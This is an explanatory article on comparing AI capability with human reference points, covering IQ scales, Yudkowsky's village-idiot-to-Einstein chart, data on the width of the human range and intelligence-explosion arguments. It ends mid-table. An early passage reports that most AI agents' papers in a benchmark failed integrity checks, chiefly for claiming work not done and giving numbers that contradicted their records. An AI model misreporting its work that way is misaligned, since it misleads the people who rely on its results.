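# Human reference points for AI capability: from "village idiot" and Einstein to "PhD-level"

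## What does it mean to place a machine on a scale of human intelligence?

People often describe what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by comparing it with a human. A journalist may call a program as clever as a schoolchild, a company may advertise a model with the knowledge of a PhD, and a researcher may report that a model beat 90 per cent of the candidates in an exam. The person, group or animal the machine is compared with is the reference point. Such comparisons are easy to understand, but it is often unclear what to measure to check whether they are true.

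Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, compared AI with scientists at an energy conference in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026. He said that at the start of the year AI "was mostly not as smart as our smartest scientist", but "now it's mostly smarter than them". This wording comes from The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026). Landymore's *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter* (2026) has "scientists" in the plural. Anadolu Agency's Turkish report, *OpenAI CEO'su Altman yapay zekanın şu an çoğu bilim insanından zeki olduğunu* (2026), gives a different claim, that AI is more intelligent than most scientists. "Mostly" could mean "at most of the things scientists do", "than most of the top scientists" or "usually". The statement could therefore describe very different machines, such as one that beats nine in ten scientists at one task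 or one that beats every scientist at nine in ten tasks.

Altman named no tasks, and for scientific work the answer depends heavily on the task. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark built with scientists at US national laboratories, gave nine AI agents published papers and an unpublished idea for continuing the work, and each agent wrote 15 follow-up papers. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set. That standard is strict, but 114 of the papers also failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. A month later Hindustan Times, in *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had used its model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers. Two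 independent groups announced "full confidence" in the proof a day after he published it. If the proof stands, it goes beyond what any scientist had achieved on that problem, though it came from a gifted mathematician working with a model. Both results concern high-level science, but someone who knew only one of them would badly misjudge the other.

The choice of people matters as much. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that a claim of "human level" depends on the mix of tasks in the test and on the sample of humans who took it, and that AI researchers often use whichever humans are easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators and paid online volunteers. They cite GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions on which experts in the relevant field average about 70 per cent and leading models had already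 passed 85 per cent. Those models beat the average expert in that sample, but one can't tell from an average whether they beat the best expert in it, let alone the best in the world.

Altman also gave no unit, so if AI has moved from below the smartest scientist to above, we can't tell from his words whether it moved a little or a lot.

Some claims of this form are much more specific. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, the programmer George Hotz (geohot, 2026) compares AI with himself and lists what it has beaten him at: short blocks of code, where OpenAI's Astra 6.2 often writes a better solution than he would; GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips; and building a server, where a group of Anthropic's models did better than he can "at least with any sort of time control". Hotz is judging his own work, and readers who don't know how good he is can learn little from this about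 programmers in general, but someone could check his claims. OpenAI's Noam Brown was less specific when he wrote that Astra 6.2 "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains" (quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). He honestly limits the claim to some domains, but doesn't name them in that sentence. thezvi found the model strong on extremely hard problems and weak at working out what the user wanted from it.

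The reference points in use fall into five kinds:

- Human extremes: the least and the most able people, such as a "village idiot", Einstein or Altman's smartest scientist.
- School and degree levels: a schoolchild, an undergraduate, or the "PhD-levels" of intelligence that OpenAI claimed for its model GPT-5 in 2025.
- Percentiles and test scores: the 90th percentile of an exam's candidates, or an IQ of 136.
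- Animals and children: a mouse, a cat, a toddler.
- Human working time: a task that takes a skilled person ten minutes, or a week.

### Order, differences and ratios

These kinds of reference point do not all support the same arithmetic. The usual terms for the difference come from *On the theory of scales of measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which distinguishes four types of scale. On a nominal scale, the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. An ordinal scale gives only order. The standard example is the hardness of minerals, where corundum is ranked 9 and diamond 10, although by direct measurement diamond is several times as hard. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal steps, so differences can be compared, but its zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length or temperature in kelvins, has equal steps and a true zero.

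"Twice as much" has a meaning only on the last type, the ratio scale. *Introductory Statistics*, a textbook, explains that a person who scores 30 on a test has twice as much of some attribute as a person who scores 15 only if a score of zero means having none of it. Percentages also require a ratio scale. Stevens's 1959 table of scale types, reprinted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists percentiles in the ordinal row and percentage variation only in the ratio row. Raw test scores are in the ordinal row, and standard scores, which include IQ, are in the interval row, followed by a question mark.

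The question mark is easier to understand once one knows where an IQ comes from. The publisher of a test gives it to a large sample of people, chosen to resemble some wider group, typically people of one age in one country. This is the reference population. Each raw score then gets a rank, namely the share of the sample that scored lower. Finally the publisher converts ranks into points on a bell curve, the normal distribution, with its mean at 100 and its standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) at 15:

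IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the bell curve has that same share of people below it. Somebody who outscores 97.7 per cent of the sample has z = 2 and hence an IQ of 130. An IQ can therefore be turned back into a statement about rarity:

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | Share of people above | About one person in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 2 |
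| 115 | 1 | 15.9% | 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 2.3% | 44 |
| 136 | 2.4 | 0.82% | 120 |
| 145 | 3 | 0.13% | 740 |

These shares are calculated from the curve, and few data support them near the top. In a sample of 2,200 people, about three would score above 145. With about eight billion people alive, the highest rank corresponds to an IQ of roughly 195. An IQ of 300, whether given to a person or to a language model that took an IQ test, would not correspond to any rank.

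A score of 130 is 30 per cent higher than a score of 100 only because the publisher chose a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the percentage doesn't measure how much more intelligent one person is than another. If the publisher had set the mean at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, as some exam boards do, the same two people with the same answers would have scores of 700 and 500, a gap of 40 per cent. With a mean of 0, the percentage could not be calculated. The same is true of temperature. The number in 20 °C is twice the number in 10 °C, but in Fahrenheit the two temperatures are 68 and 50, and in kelvins, which start at absolute zero, the warmer one is about 3.5 per cent higher.

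The step from 100 to 115 is as large as the step from 115 to 130 in IQ points because the conversion makes it so, but nobody knows whether the two steps are equal in ability. Suppose someone timed ten thousand people over a mile and gave each a "running quotient" by the same procedure. The quotients would form a bell curve whatever the times looked like, and they would stay the same if the fastest hundred runners all became twice as fast, since the order would not change. *The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, puts the fastest people at about four times the speed of mediocre runners over a mile. That ratio can be calculated from the times but not from the quotients, and for intelligence there is no measurement comparable to the times.

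Statisticians have argued over Stevens's types for decades. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that the criticisms made when Stevens proposed his terminology were never answered, and they object to its revival as a guide for designing statistical software. Their dispute doesn't affect the point about scores of 130 and 100, because a percentage that changes when someone relabels the scale can't be a fact about the two people being compared.

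Most of the five kinds of reference point are ordinal at best. A PhD ranks above a bachelor's degree, but no one has established how much more intelligence it requires. Animals may not even fall into a single order, since a bird that hides thousands of seeds and finds them again beats most people at that task. Working time is the exception, because hours have a true zero and equal units. Romero and colleagues think that labelling software problems with the hours an engineer needs allows a more meaningful comparison than a benchmark score does. However, a model that can complete a four-hour task does not necessarily have twice the ability of one that stops at two hours, since the longer task may be a series of easy steps.

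Romero and colleagues themselves try to build a ratio scale out of rarity. They place a question at level L = −log(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. With logarithms to base 10, a question that everyone can answer scores 0, one that one person in ten can answer scores 1, and one that one person in a hundred can answer scores 2. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the whole world, so they ask a language model to estimate p from the results of narrower groups, such as pupils in international school tests, and the scale's accuracy depends on those estimates. A question that half of humanity can answer scores 0.3, and one that only one person in 44 can answer scores 1.6, more than five times as high. The same gap looked like 30 per cent in IQ points, and neither figure measures how much more intelligent one person is than another.

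### What the horizontal axis of a chart may stand for

Many people picture intelligence as a line with minds marked along it. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the best-known chart of this kind, which puts the "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side. The distances on such a line need a meaning, which an ordinal scale can't supply because it only ranks minds. They could measure at least three different things, which AI Impacts distinguishes.

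The scale could measure performance, meaning how well each mind does on some set of tasks. Performance on a single task can be measured quite exactly. In chess, for example, Elo ratings can be used to calculate the likely result of a match between any two players. AI Impacts puts a beginner at around 800 and a world champion at around 2800. By the usual formula, a player who is 2,000 points behind can expect about one point in 100,000 games. Elo is an interval scale, so adding 1,000 to every rating would change no prediction, and the ratings do not show that the champion is "three and a half times" as good as the beginner. Intelligence in general has no such measure, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it uses "performance" only for the rough, intuitive spectrum that people have in mind when they speak of superhuman machines or clever animals.

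A second candidate is difference in design, meaning how differently two brains, or a brain and a program, are built. The beginner's and the champion's brains are nearly identical compared with those of other animals, let alone with computers. A chess program rated 2800 matches the champion's rating, 2,000 points above the beginner's, but its design is very different from that of either human brain. The champion is therefore closer to the program in performance but closer to the beginner in design.

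The third is the effort it takes to build a machine that performs at a given level. AI Impacts uses no formal unit for this and instead asks how the distance from the least to the most able human compares with the distance from a mouse to a human, or from a rock to a mouse. Effort can diverge from both of the other quantities. The chess program plays better on a faster computer, which requires no change of design and only the expense of buying the hardware. In the opposite case, a brain-dead person's brain is often very similar in structure to a living one but performs no tasks, and an engineer who had built a machine equivalent to it might still have nearly all the hard work ahead.

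Placing minds on a single line makes it easy to confuse how similar their designs are, how much they can do, and how much effort it takes to build them. A common argument starts from the similarity of human brains, concludes that all humans sit close together on the line, and then expects AI to pass quickly from the least able person to the most able. AI Impacts doubts that similar designs imply little engineering effort between them. Breaking a random part will often make a machine worse, but that doesn't show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Similarly, two people with almost the same brain can differ greatly in ability, and an engineer may learn very little from that difference about how hard it is to get from one to the other.

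## What does the scale from "village idiot" to Einstein claim?

Yudkowsky published the chart in *My Childhood Role Model*, a May 2008 essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, but he had been showing it to audiences since at least 2006. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian organisation concerned with the risks of very capable machines. The essay has three charts, each a horizontal line marked with names but no numbers or units.

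The first scale shows only people, with the "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right. Yudkowsky presents it as the scale of everyday life. On the second, which is his own, a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the line continues to the right with no more names. The third adds an average human, a college professor and a "transhuman" to those four and spaces all seven evenly. Yudkowsky attributes it to others, because the researcher Carl Shulman had noticed that some academics who discussed enhancing humans with technology seemed to have such a scale in mind.

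Yudkowsky calls the everyday scale "parochial". People deal socially only with other people, so the least and most able humans they meet seem to mark the two ends of intelligence. His own chart measures distance in "the space of brain designs". Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ, he thinks, by minor genetic "engine tweaks", while a chimp's brain differs far more from both. He places a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet, and various superminds from science fiction to the right of Einstein. He admits that this is generalising from fictional evidence, so these examples can't prove that the line extends far beyond Einstein, but they illustrate that putting him at the end of the everyday scale was an assumption.

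On Yudkowsky's second chart, a machine that has reached the village idiot's level has almost reached Einstein's, and most of the scale lies beyond them both. Someone who pictures the first chart will instead think that such a machine still has nearly the whole scale ahead of it. They will also take Einstein to be close to the limit of what a mind can be, so a machine "smarter than Einstein" will sound to them like a slightly better physicist.

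He had already made the point in words in Yudkowsky (2006), a draft of the book chapter published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He writes that when people hear the word "intelligence", they think of Einstein instead of humans. They have in mind the differences between people, which psychologists summarise in a statistic called g, based on the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He likens g to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants", and distinguishes it from the ability that took humans to the Moon, which separates all humans from all lizards. Someone who confuses the two may decide that intelligence is no match for a gun or for money, and forget that no other species has invented either. In this version, the whole range from village idiot to Einstein is "a small dot on the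 range from amoeba to human".

### Hofstadter's objection

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the second chart in 2006 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He told Yudkowsky that it seemed wrong and that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, as Hofstadter was one of his childhood heroes. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had first encountered the idea of a Jupiter Brain at twelve.

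The essay doesn't give Hofstadter's reasons, so readers on Overcoming Bias guessed at them. One suggested that he thought the village idiot was closer to a chimp than to Einstein. Another noticed that Yudkowsky's line changed from solid to dotted towards the right. Scientists often use a dotted line for projections beyond the data, so Hofstadter may have expected the most able real mind to be at the end of the solid part.

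Several readers defended Hofstadter's placement, whatever he meant by it. One argued that Einstein could understand and solve many times more problems than the village idiot, and that a scale of intelligence should show this rather than anatomy. Another pointed out that a mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, the parts Yudkowsky had listed. This is a serious problem for the essay, because if sharing those parts puts two minds close together, the mouse belongs next to Einstein too. Yudkowsky needs a finer measure of brain design to separate them, and he doesn't give one.

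Anna Salamon, later Yudkowsky's co-author, distinguished two quantities the chart might show. The first was the effort needed to design a mind. On that measure, she thought it obvious that chimps are much further from humans than humans are from each other, because the genetic differences took much longer to evolve. The second was what a mind can accomplish, for example in inventing technology, and there she found the same claim less obvious. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two scales would differ as much as his readers supposed.

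He also warned them against judging by accomplishment. One can always choose a measure that puts Einstein far ahead, he wrote, such as the number of times someone has invented general relativity. Einstein scores one, while the village idiot and nearly every physicist who ever lived score zero. A contributor to a later discussion, *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, similarly objected to such examples because these feats are by definition at or beyond the top of human ability, so most people would fail at them however narrow the human range was. This objection is correct, but it only removes a bad argument for a wide range and doesn't show that the range is narrow.

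Yudkowsky asked whether a scale natural to a chimp, or to a machine far more intelligent than humans, would place the village idiot and Einstein so far apart. In the essay he says that a chimp couldn't tell them apart. That is probably true, but it may only show how little a chimp can judge. A person who knows no mathematics can't tell a student's proof from a great mathematician's, even though the two may be very different. The machine's judgment would be better evidence, but no such machine exists.

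Yudkowsky's other worry was that accomplishments depend on circumstances. If one of two Einsteins with identical brains is in an asylum while the other is free to do physics, the free one will look far more intelligent. Yudkowsky wanted the chart to show whatever in the brain produces the accomplishments. That is reasonable, but it makes the chart hard to test, because people show their ability only through what they do.

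### Who is the "village idiot"?

Psychologists described human ability by its extremes long before anyone put machines on the same scale. Wechsler (1935) begins by comparing the mathematical ability of "an Einstein" with that of the average man, "let alone those of a moron or idiot". Wechsler, whose name is now on the best-known IQ tests, wanted to know whether people really differ as much as such examples suggest.

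In Wechsler's day, "idiot" was still a clinical term for the most severe grade of what doctors now call intellectual disability. "Imbecile" and "moron" were the terms for the milder grades. Even the clinical meaning was imprecise. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Francis Galton, the Victorian pioneer of statistics, counted 400 "idiots and imbeciles" in every million people in Britain, but thought the name inappropriate for 30 per cent of them, which left 280. On the bell curve used for modern IQ scores, the lowest 280 in a million score below about 48.

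The clinical terms have since become insults, and in ordinary speech a "village idiot" is somebody known locally as a simpleton. If he is the lowest scorer in a village of 500, the same curve puts him at about 57. He can talk, tell a joke and find his way home, and he does far better than a chimp on most tasks people care about. A person with the most severe intellectual disability may be unable to speak or feed himself. A healthy chimp would do better at many tasks, so on a scale of performance this person would belong to the left of the chimp. Yudkowsky doesn't say which of the two he means. His chart looks most convincing to a reader who pictures the first man, but then it leaves out the bottom of the human range and makes that range look narrower than it is.

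In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good referred only to the top of the human range when he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses "any man however clever" in all intellectual activities. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that Good proposed machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, then spot further improvements and quickly leave humans far behind. He called this the "intelligence explosion". His argument does not depend on how large the gap is between the cleverest and least clever people.

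### How later writers changed the comparison

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the chart in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He suggests that Einstein is probably closer to a village idiot than to a superintelligence. This compares the human range with the distance above it, whereas Yudkowsky had mostly compared it with the distance below. The distance from chimp to human is between two creatures that exist, but no one has observed a superintelligence, so anyone imagining one can place it as far above humans as they like.

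*Plenty of room above us*, an online essay, compares the gap between the village idiot and Einstein with the gap between the village idiot and a mouse. This comparison is easier to accept than Yudkowsky's with a chimp, but harder than his earlier one with an amoeba. A person could agree that the human range is tiny compared with the distance between an amoeba and a human, and still side with Hofstadter about the chimp.

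In January 2015 the blogger Tim Urban brought the two figures to a much larger public with his pair of illustrated posts, *The AI Revolution*. *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015) describes the posts as probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book. Urban turned the chart into a sequence of events, in a passage that *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (Kottke, 2015) quotes. In it, a system at the level of a village idiot has the goal of improving its own intelligence. It may then reach Einstein's level, where improving itself is easier and each step is larger, and go on to well beyond any human.

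Two years later, Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrated the idea with hypothetical dates. Suppose AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimp in 2030. A forecaster who spaces the levels evenly would expect it to match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's spacing, for all anyone knows, AI could reach the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, had found this very convincing when he first heard it. He wrote that the gap between mice and chimps is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein trivial "in any objective terms we choose". His examples were evolutionary work, number of neurons, brain structure and performance on tasks, though Hofstadter's defenders would reject the last.

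### Three claims in one picture

By this point the chart represents three claims: that minds can be far more capable than Einstein's, that human brains are similar in design, and that machines will therefore pass quickly from the level of the least able person to that of the most able. The 2008 essay argues for the first two but doesn't estimate how long machines will take to cover that range.

The usual argument for the first claim is that human brains have limits unrelated to intelligence itself. *Plenty of room above us* mentions the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. Yudkowsky adds that a brain with trillions of synapses needs its full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. He thinks evolution shaped it for hunting and for arguing over the meat, and compares Einstein doing physics with it to building the fastest car ever made out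 of Jello. A machine need not share these limits. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* considers whether the world may be too unpredictable for extra intelligence to be of much use, and finds that this sets no meaningful upper bound in practice. These arguments make it very plausible that intelligence can exceed Einstein's, but they don't show by how much.

The second claim has a more exact argument behind it, which Yudkowsky takes from evolutionary psychology. Suppose a complex organ needs ten genes, and half the population carries each of them, independently of the others. The share of people with all ten is then

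(1/2)^10 = 1/1024

Natural selection can hardly favour an organ that works in only one person in a thousand. A new part can spread only if nearly everyone already has the parts it depends on, so all healthy members of a sexually reproducing species end up with the same complicated machinery. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. This is good reason to think that Einstein had no brain organ that other people lack, but it doesn't limit how much better the same organ can work in one person than in another.

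AI Impacts explains why one should expect such differences anyway. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, and selection takes time to remove them. If many of them affect the brain, people will differ noticeably in ability, whether or not a healthy brain is hard to improve.

The third claim depends on how much work separates a mediocre machine from an excellent one. The time a machine takes to cross the human range is

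T = W / R

where W is the work needed to get from the least able person's level to the most able person's, and R is the amount of work that developers complete in a year. Take some invented numbers. If it takes 100 units of work to reach the village idiot and 1 more unit to reach Einstein, and developers complete 5 units a year, the first stretch takes 20 years and the second about ten weeks. If the second stretch takes 50 units, it lasts ten years.

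The small number depends on the assumption that a small difference in design takes little work to produce. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* describes the argument that AI therefore won't spend years "being employable but cognitively limited" before it is superhuman, and calls this whole line of reasoning wrong. One problem is that a small change can still be hard to find. A programmer can spend a week looking for a single wrong character. Yudkowsky's own comparison with chimps also involves a small change that was hard to produce. In the 2006 chapter, he says humans have a brain three times as large and a prefrontal cortex six times as large. That is modest next to the difference in what the two species can do, yet it took evolution millions of years to produce.

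Another problem is that AI developers don't build an AI by turning a chimp's brain into a human one. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky stresses that humans share one brain architecture, while two AI designs may be less alike than a person and a petunia. If so, developers may never take the route on which two human brains are a short distance apart, and their own route from mediocre to excellent performance could be much longer or much shorter.

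The first claim can be true even if the third is false. Machines might take thirty years to get from the village idiot to Einstein and then go far beyond him. Yudkowsky would then be right about the room above Einstein, but anyone who had expected a crossing in weeks would be wrong. Machines could also pass through the human range in a month and stall soon afterwards. A forecaster who accepts the chart because Einstein is obviously not the limit has therefore not yet accepted any claim about speed.

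Yudkowsky did expect rapid progress, but for a different reason. In the 2006 chapter he imagines an "AI arrow" that creeps past mice and chimps while everyone still calls it dumb, then crosses "the tiny gap from infra-idiot to ultra-Einstein" in about a month. He says he doesn't find this exact scenario plausible, mostly because he doesn't expect a steady creep. He thinks progress may jump once an AI can improve its own code. Urban's story also relies on self-improvement. In the formula, this is an argument that R will rise sharply, which could make T short even if W is large.

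How sharply R would rise depends on what Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment, roughly how much further improvement each gain in intelligence makes possible. He treats this as a set of open questions. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* doesn't rule out a rise to dominance within days or weeks, partly because nobody has established a minimum time for it, but the lack of a known minimum is not evidence that the time will be short. The chart doesn't show how fast the rise would be either, because it doesn't mark the point at which a machine can speed up AI research. That point could lie to the left of the village idiot, if the machine is good at programming and bad at nearly everything else, or well to the right of Einstein.

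## How wide is the human range, and how fast have machines crossed it?

The time machines take to get from a village idiot's level to Einstein's depends partly on how far apart the two are, and Yudkowsky's chart has no units for that distance. Psychologists and economists have compared the least and most able people on tasks with countable results. AI researchers have timed how quickly machines moved through the human range in games and competitions where people have ratings.

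### How much people differ

Wechsler thought people differ less than they suppose. For *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935) he collected about ninety sets of measurements, the smallest on some 200 people and the largest on nearly 100,000. Some were of bodies, such as pulse and the weight of the brain, and others of performance, such as high jumping and card sorting. In each he compared the 2nd person in every thousand with the 999th. He left out the very last person at each end because one freak result or one mistake can change an extreme value a great deal. William Stephenson, a psychologist who reviewed the book in 1936, lists some of the ratios:

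| Measure | 999th person relative to 2nd |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| A hard learning task (substitution test) | 3.81 |

Most of the ratios are between 1 and 3, and they tend to be larger for more complex abilities. Wechsler was fond of mathematical constants and had once suggested that the greatest human differences have a ratio of 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. Stephenson teased him for it but accepted the method.

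The method covers the bottom of Yudkowsky's chart better than the top. The person ranked second from the bottom in a thousand is as rare as the lowest scorer in a village of 500. But about 16 million people alive today would rank at or above the 999th person, and very few of them are comparable to Einstein.

The ratios also depend on the unit. In kelvins, the body temperatures of the same two people differ by less than 1 per cent. An IQ in the 1930s was usually a child's "mental age" divided by the child's real age, and nobody had shown that a mental age of ten is twice as much of anything as a mental age of five. Wechsler started from the literal meaning of "capacity", which is volume, such as the amount of air a person's lungs can hold. Turkheimer, in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, considers this chapter a turning point in the history of intelligence testing but disagrees with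 its conclusion. Lung capacity can be measured in litres, but no one has found a comparable unit for intelligence.

Stephenson's main objection was also about units. About 400 students a year took an intelligence test for entrance to University College London, and he put the scores near the two extremes at 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. The candidates had only a short time for each question, so slow ones rarely finished any, while quick ones got through 400 or more in two hours. He expected the ratio to grow with a longer test, and to reach the hundreds with a wide enough range of people. An examiner can more or less choose the ratio by choosing the questions. On a very hard test the ratio may not exist, because the lowest score can be zero. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100, according to AI Impacts.

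Differences are much larger in the output of complex work. William Shockley, who had shared a Nobel prize for the transistor and later became notorious as a eugenicist, found in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) that some people produced scientific publications at least fifty times as fast as others. AI Impacts takes a lower figure from his work, which is that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous.

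Shockley's explanation makes these numbers compatible with Wechsler's. To publish a paper, a researcher has to get past eight hurdles, such as thinking of a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write, and making the changes a journal wants. If p₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the second and so on, then

output ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

Someone who is 50 per cent better than average at all eight hurdles has 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6 times the average output. A tenfold difference in output needs an advantage of only about 33 per cent at each hurdle, and a fiftyfold difference needs 63 per cent. Wechsler found larger differences than that in card sorting.

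*William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, a post on the blog Dynamic Ecology, points out that two of the eight hurdles are about coping with rejection, which few people would call intelligence. One reader calculated that if performance on each hurdle is independent, only 0.39 per cent of researchers are above average on all eight. Other readers preferred to explain high output by the "Matthew effect", in which early success brings money and collaborators, which bring more success. If so, the number of papers someone publishes partly measures how well their career began.

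How far the best researcher appears to be from the rest also depends heavily on the choice of axis. Taking logarithms turns the formula's product into a sum, and a sum of many independent parts tends towards a bell curve. Statisticians call such output log-normal. The best researcher is far off to the right on an axis of papers, where Hofstadter wanted Einstein, but on an axis of the logarithm of papers, the same researcher is at the edge of a bell curve, about as far from the middle as the least productive colleague on the other side.

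Later data also show that the gap between the best workers and the rest varies widely by job. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), an informal research review by a careers organisation, reports that in many ordinary jobs the best tenth of workers produce about a quarter of the output, on average three times as much per person as the other nine-tenths. Among founders backed by Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, about 1 per cent held 80 per cent of the equity, nearly 400 times as much per person as the rest.

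These founders are surely not 400 times as able. As the review notes, lottery winnings are just as unequal, although every ticket had the same chance. Citations can concentrate on a few scientists because people cite whatever others already cite. Luck doesn't explain all of the inequality, however, since scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, predict how much the contestants later publish.

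AI Impacts argues from such multiples that the distance from mediocre to genius may be many times larger than the distance from the bottom to mediocre. If a mediocre researcher produces 1 unit and the best produces 10, nine-tenths of the range from zero to the best lies between them. But this treats zero output as the bottom of intelligence. A mouse, a chimp and nearly all humans have published no research papers, so counting papers would put the average person level with the mouse. AI Impacts is also unsure how common such large multiples are, and how much they are due to general ability rather than training or character.

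Measurements of animals and people on the same task are more useful here. In a 1960s experiment, subjects learned to pick the odd object out of a set. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimps 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. Counted in trials, the children were about midway between the chimps and the best humans. As a ratio, the best humans learned 5.5 times as fast as the children, who learned only 1.7 times as fast as the chimps. This favours Hofstadter's placement of Einstein over Yudkowsky's. But this is one old experiment on one task, and small children are a poor substitute for the least able adults.

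### Why nearly identical brains can differ so much

Even if human brains are very similar, people's performance could still differ this much. Katja Grace of AI Impacts suggests that the smartest people may simply be "better instantiations of the same design". She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike. Some reach hundreds of miles an hour, while others barely crawl because something in them is broken. Their owner is also building a car from scratch and hopes that once it can crawl, it will soon match the fastest ones. But repairing a broken rocket car takes an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already done, whereas engineers took something like two centuries to get from the first crawling car to a rocket car.

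In people, harmful mutations may do the breaking. Suppose each person is born with U new mutations that slightly harm the brain, and natural selection removes a share s of all such mutations in every generation. The average number per person, n, rises until as many disappear as arrive:

s × n = U, so n = U / s

With the invented values U = 1 and s = 0.01, people carry 100 of these mutations on average. The mutations are distributed randomly among people, so the standard deviation is √100 = 10. About one person in forty has 120 or more, and a similar share has 80 or fewer. Everyone in this population has the same brain design, yet they differ in ability. The number of mutations depends on how fast they arise and how strongly selection acts against them, not on how hard the brain was to design or would be to improve.

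Grace concludes that we would see a wide range of human ability whether or not intelligence is easy to engineer, so the range is very weak evidence of how easy it is. She allows that it would be stronger evidence if the harm done by a single mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human.

The argument removes one reason to expect machines to cross the human range quickly, without giving any reason to expect a slow crossing. One of Grace's readers asked why computers couldn't also become better instances of the same design, and do so fast. She answered that the best AI is by definition the best anyone has built, and that with so much effort going into the field, it would be strange to have a good design only in broken copies. Her answer seems right for cars but less secure for software, because a program may perform badly only for lack of computing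 power, which its owner can buy.

Scott Alexander, who once found Yudkowsky's chart convincing, wrote his Slate Star Codex post because Grace's data on games contradicted it. He usually likes explanations based on mutations, but thought this one left the main puzzle unsolved. Even if mutations explain why people differ, the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems far greater than that between an average person and Einstein.

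One of Alexander's own suggestions is that people use very little of their brains for a task like chess. He compares a bad player to a child whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages only a couple of operations a second, however fast the computer is. A person who gets checkmated on the second move may be playing almost as badly as possible, so the human range in chess would start near the bottom of the scale. Driving should then be different, because brains evolved to recognise objects and move around them. But in 2017 Alexander thought self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers.

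He then considers whether the human range is immense. On an imaginary "zoological IQ", a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still far ahead of the chimp, but most of the scale lies between the village idiot and Einstein. If developers take five years to reach the chimp's 20 points and continue at 4 points a year, they need another 7.5 years to reach the village idiot and then 37.5 years to reach Einstein.

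Alexander looked for a real measure to replace the invented one, but the answer again depended on how the gaps were compared. The encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what one would expect for its body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimp is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimp to human is larger as a difference (5 units against 2). Brain volume doesn't settle the question either. In a sample of 46 men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450, while the smallest of those brains was 550 to 775 cubic centimetres larger than a chimp's. Alexander calls the two distances about the same, although the second is larger, and he offers brain size only as a very weak proxy.

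A wide human range would be only partly reassuring. Machines improving at a steady pace would need a long time to cross it, as they did in chess. But it would also mean that evolution covered an enormous distance in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design is right. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but is easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. He admits that the comparison doesn't match the AI he knew, where each better chess program took a lot of work.

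### How long machines took in games and competitions

AI Impacts collected the cases in which people had watched machines climb through the human range:

| Game | Starting level | Final level | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo 1300 | Elo 2800, a world champion's rating | about 40 years |
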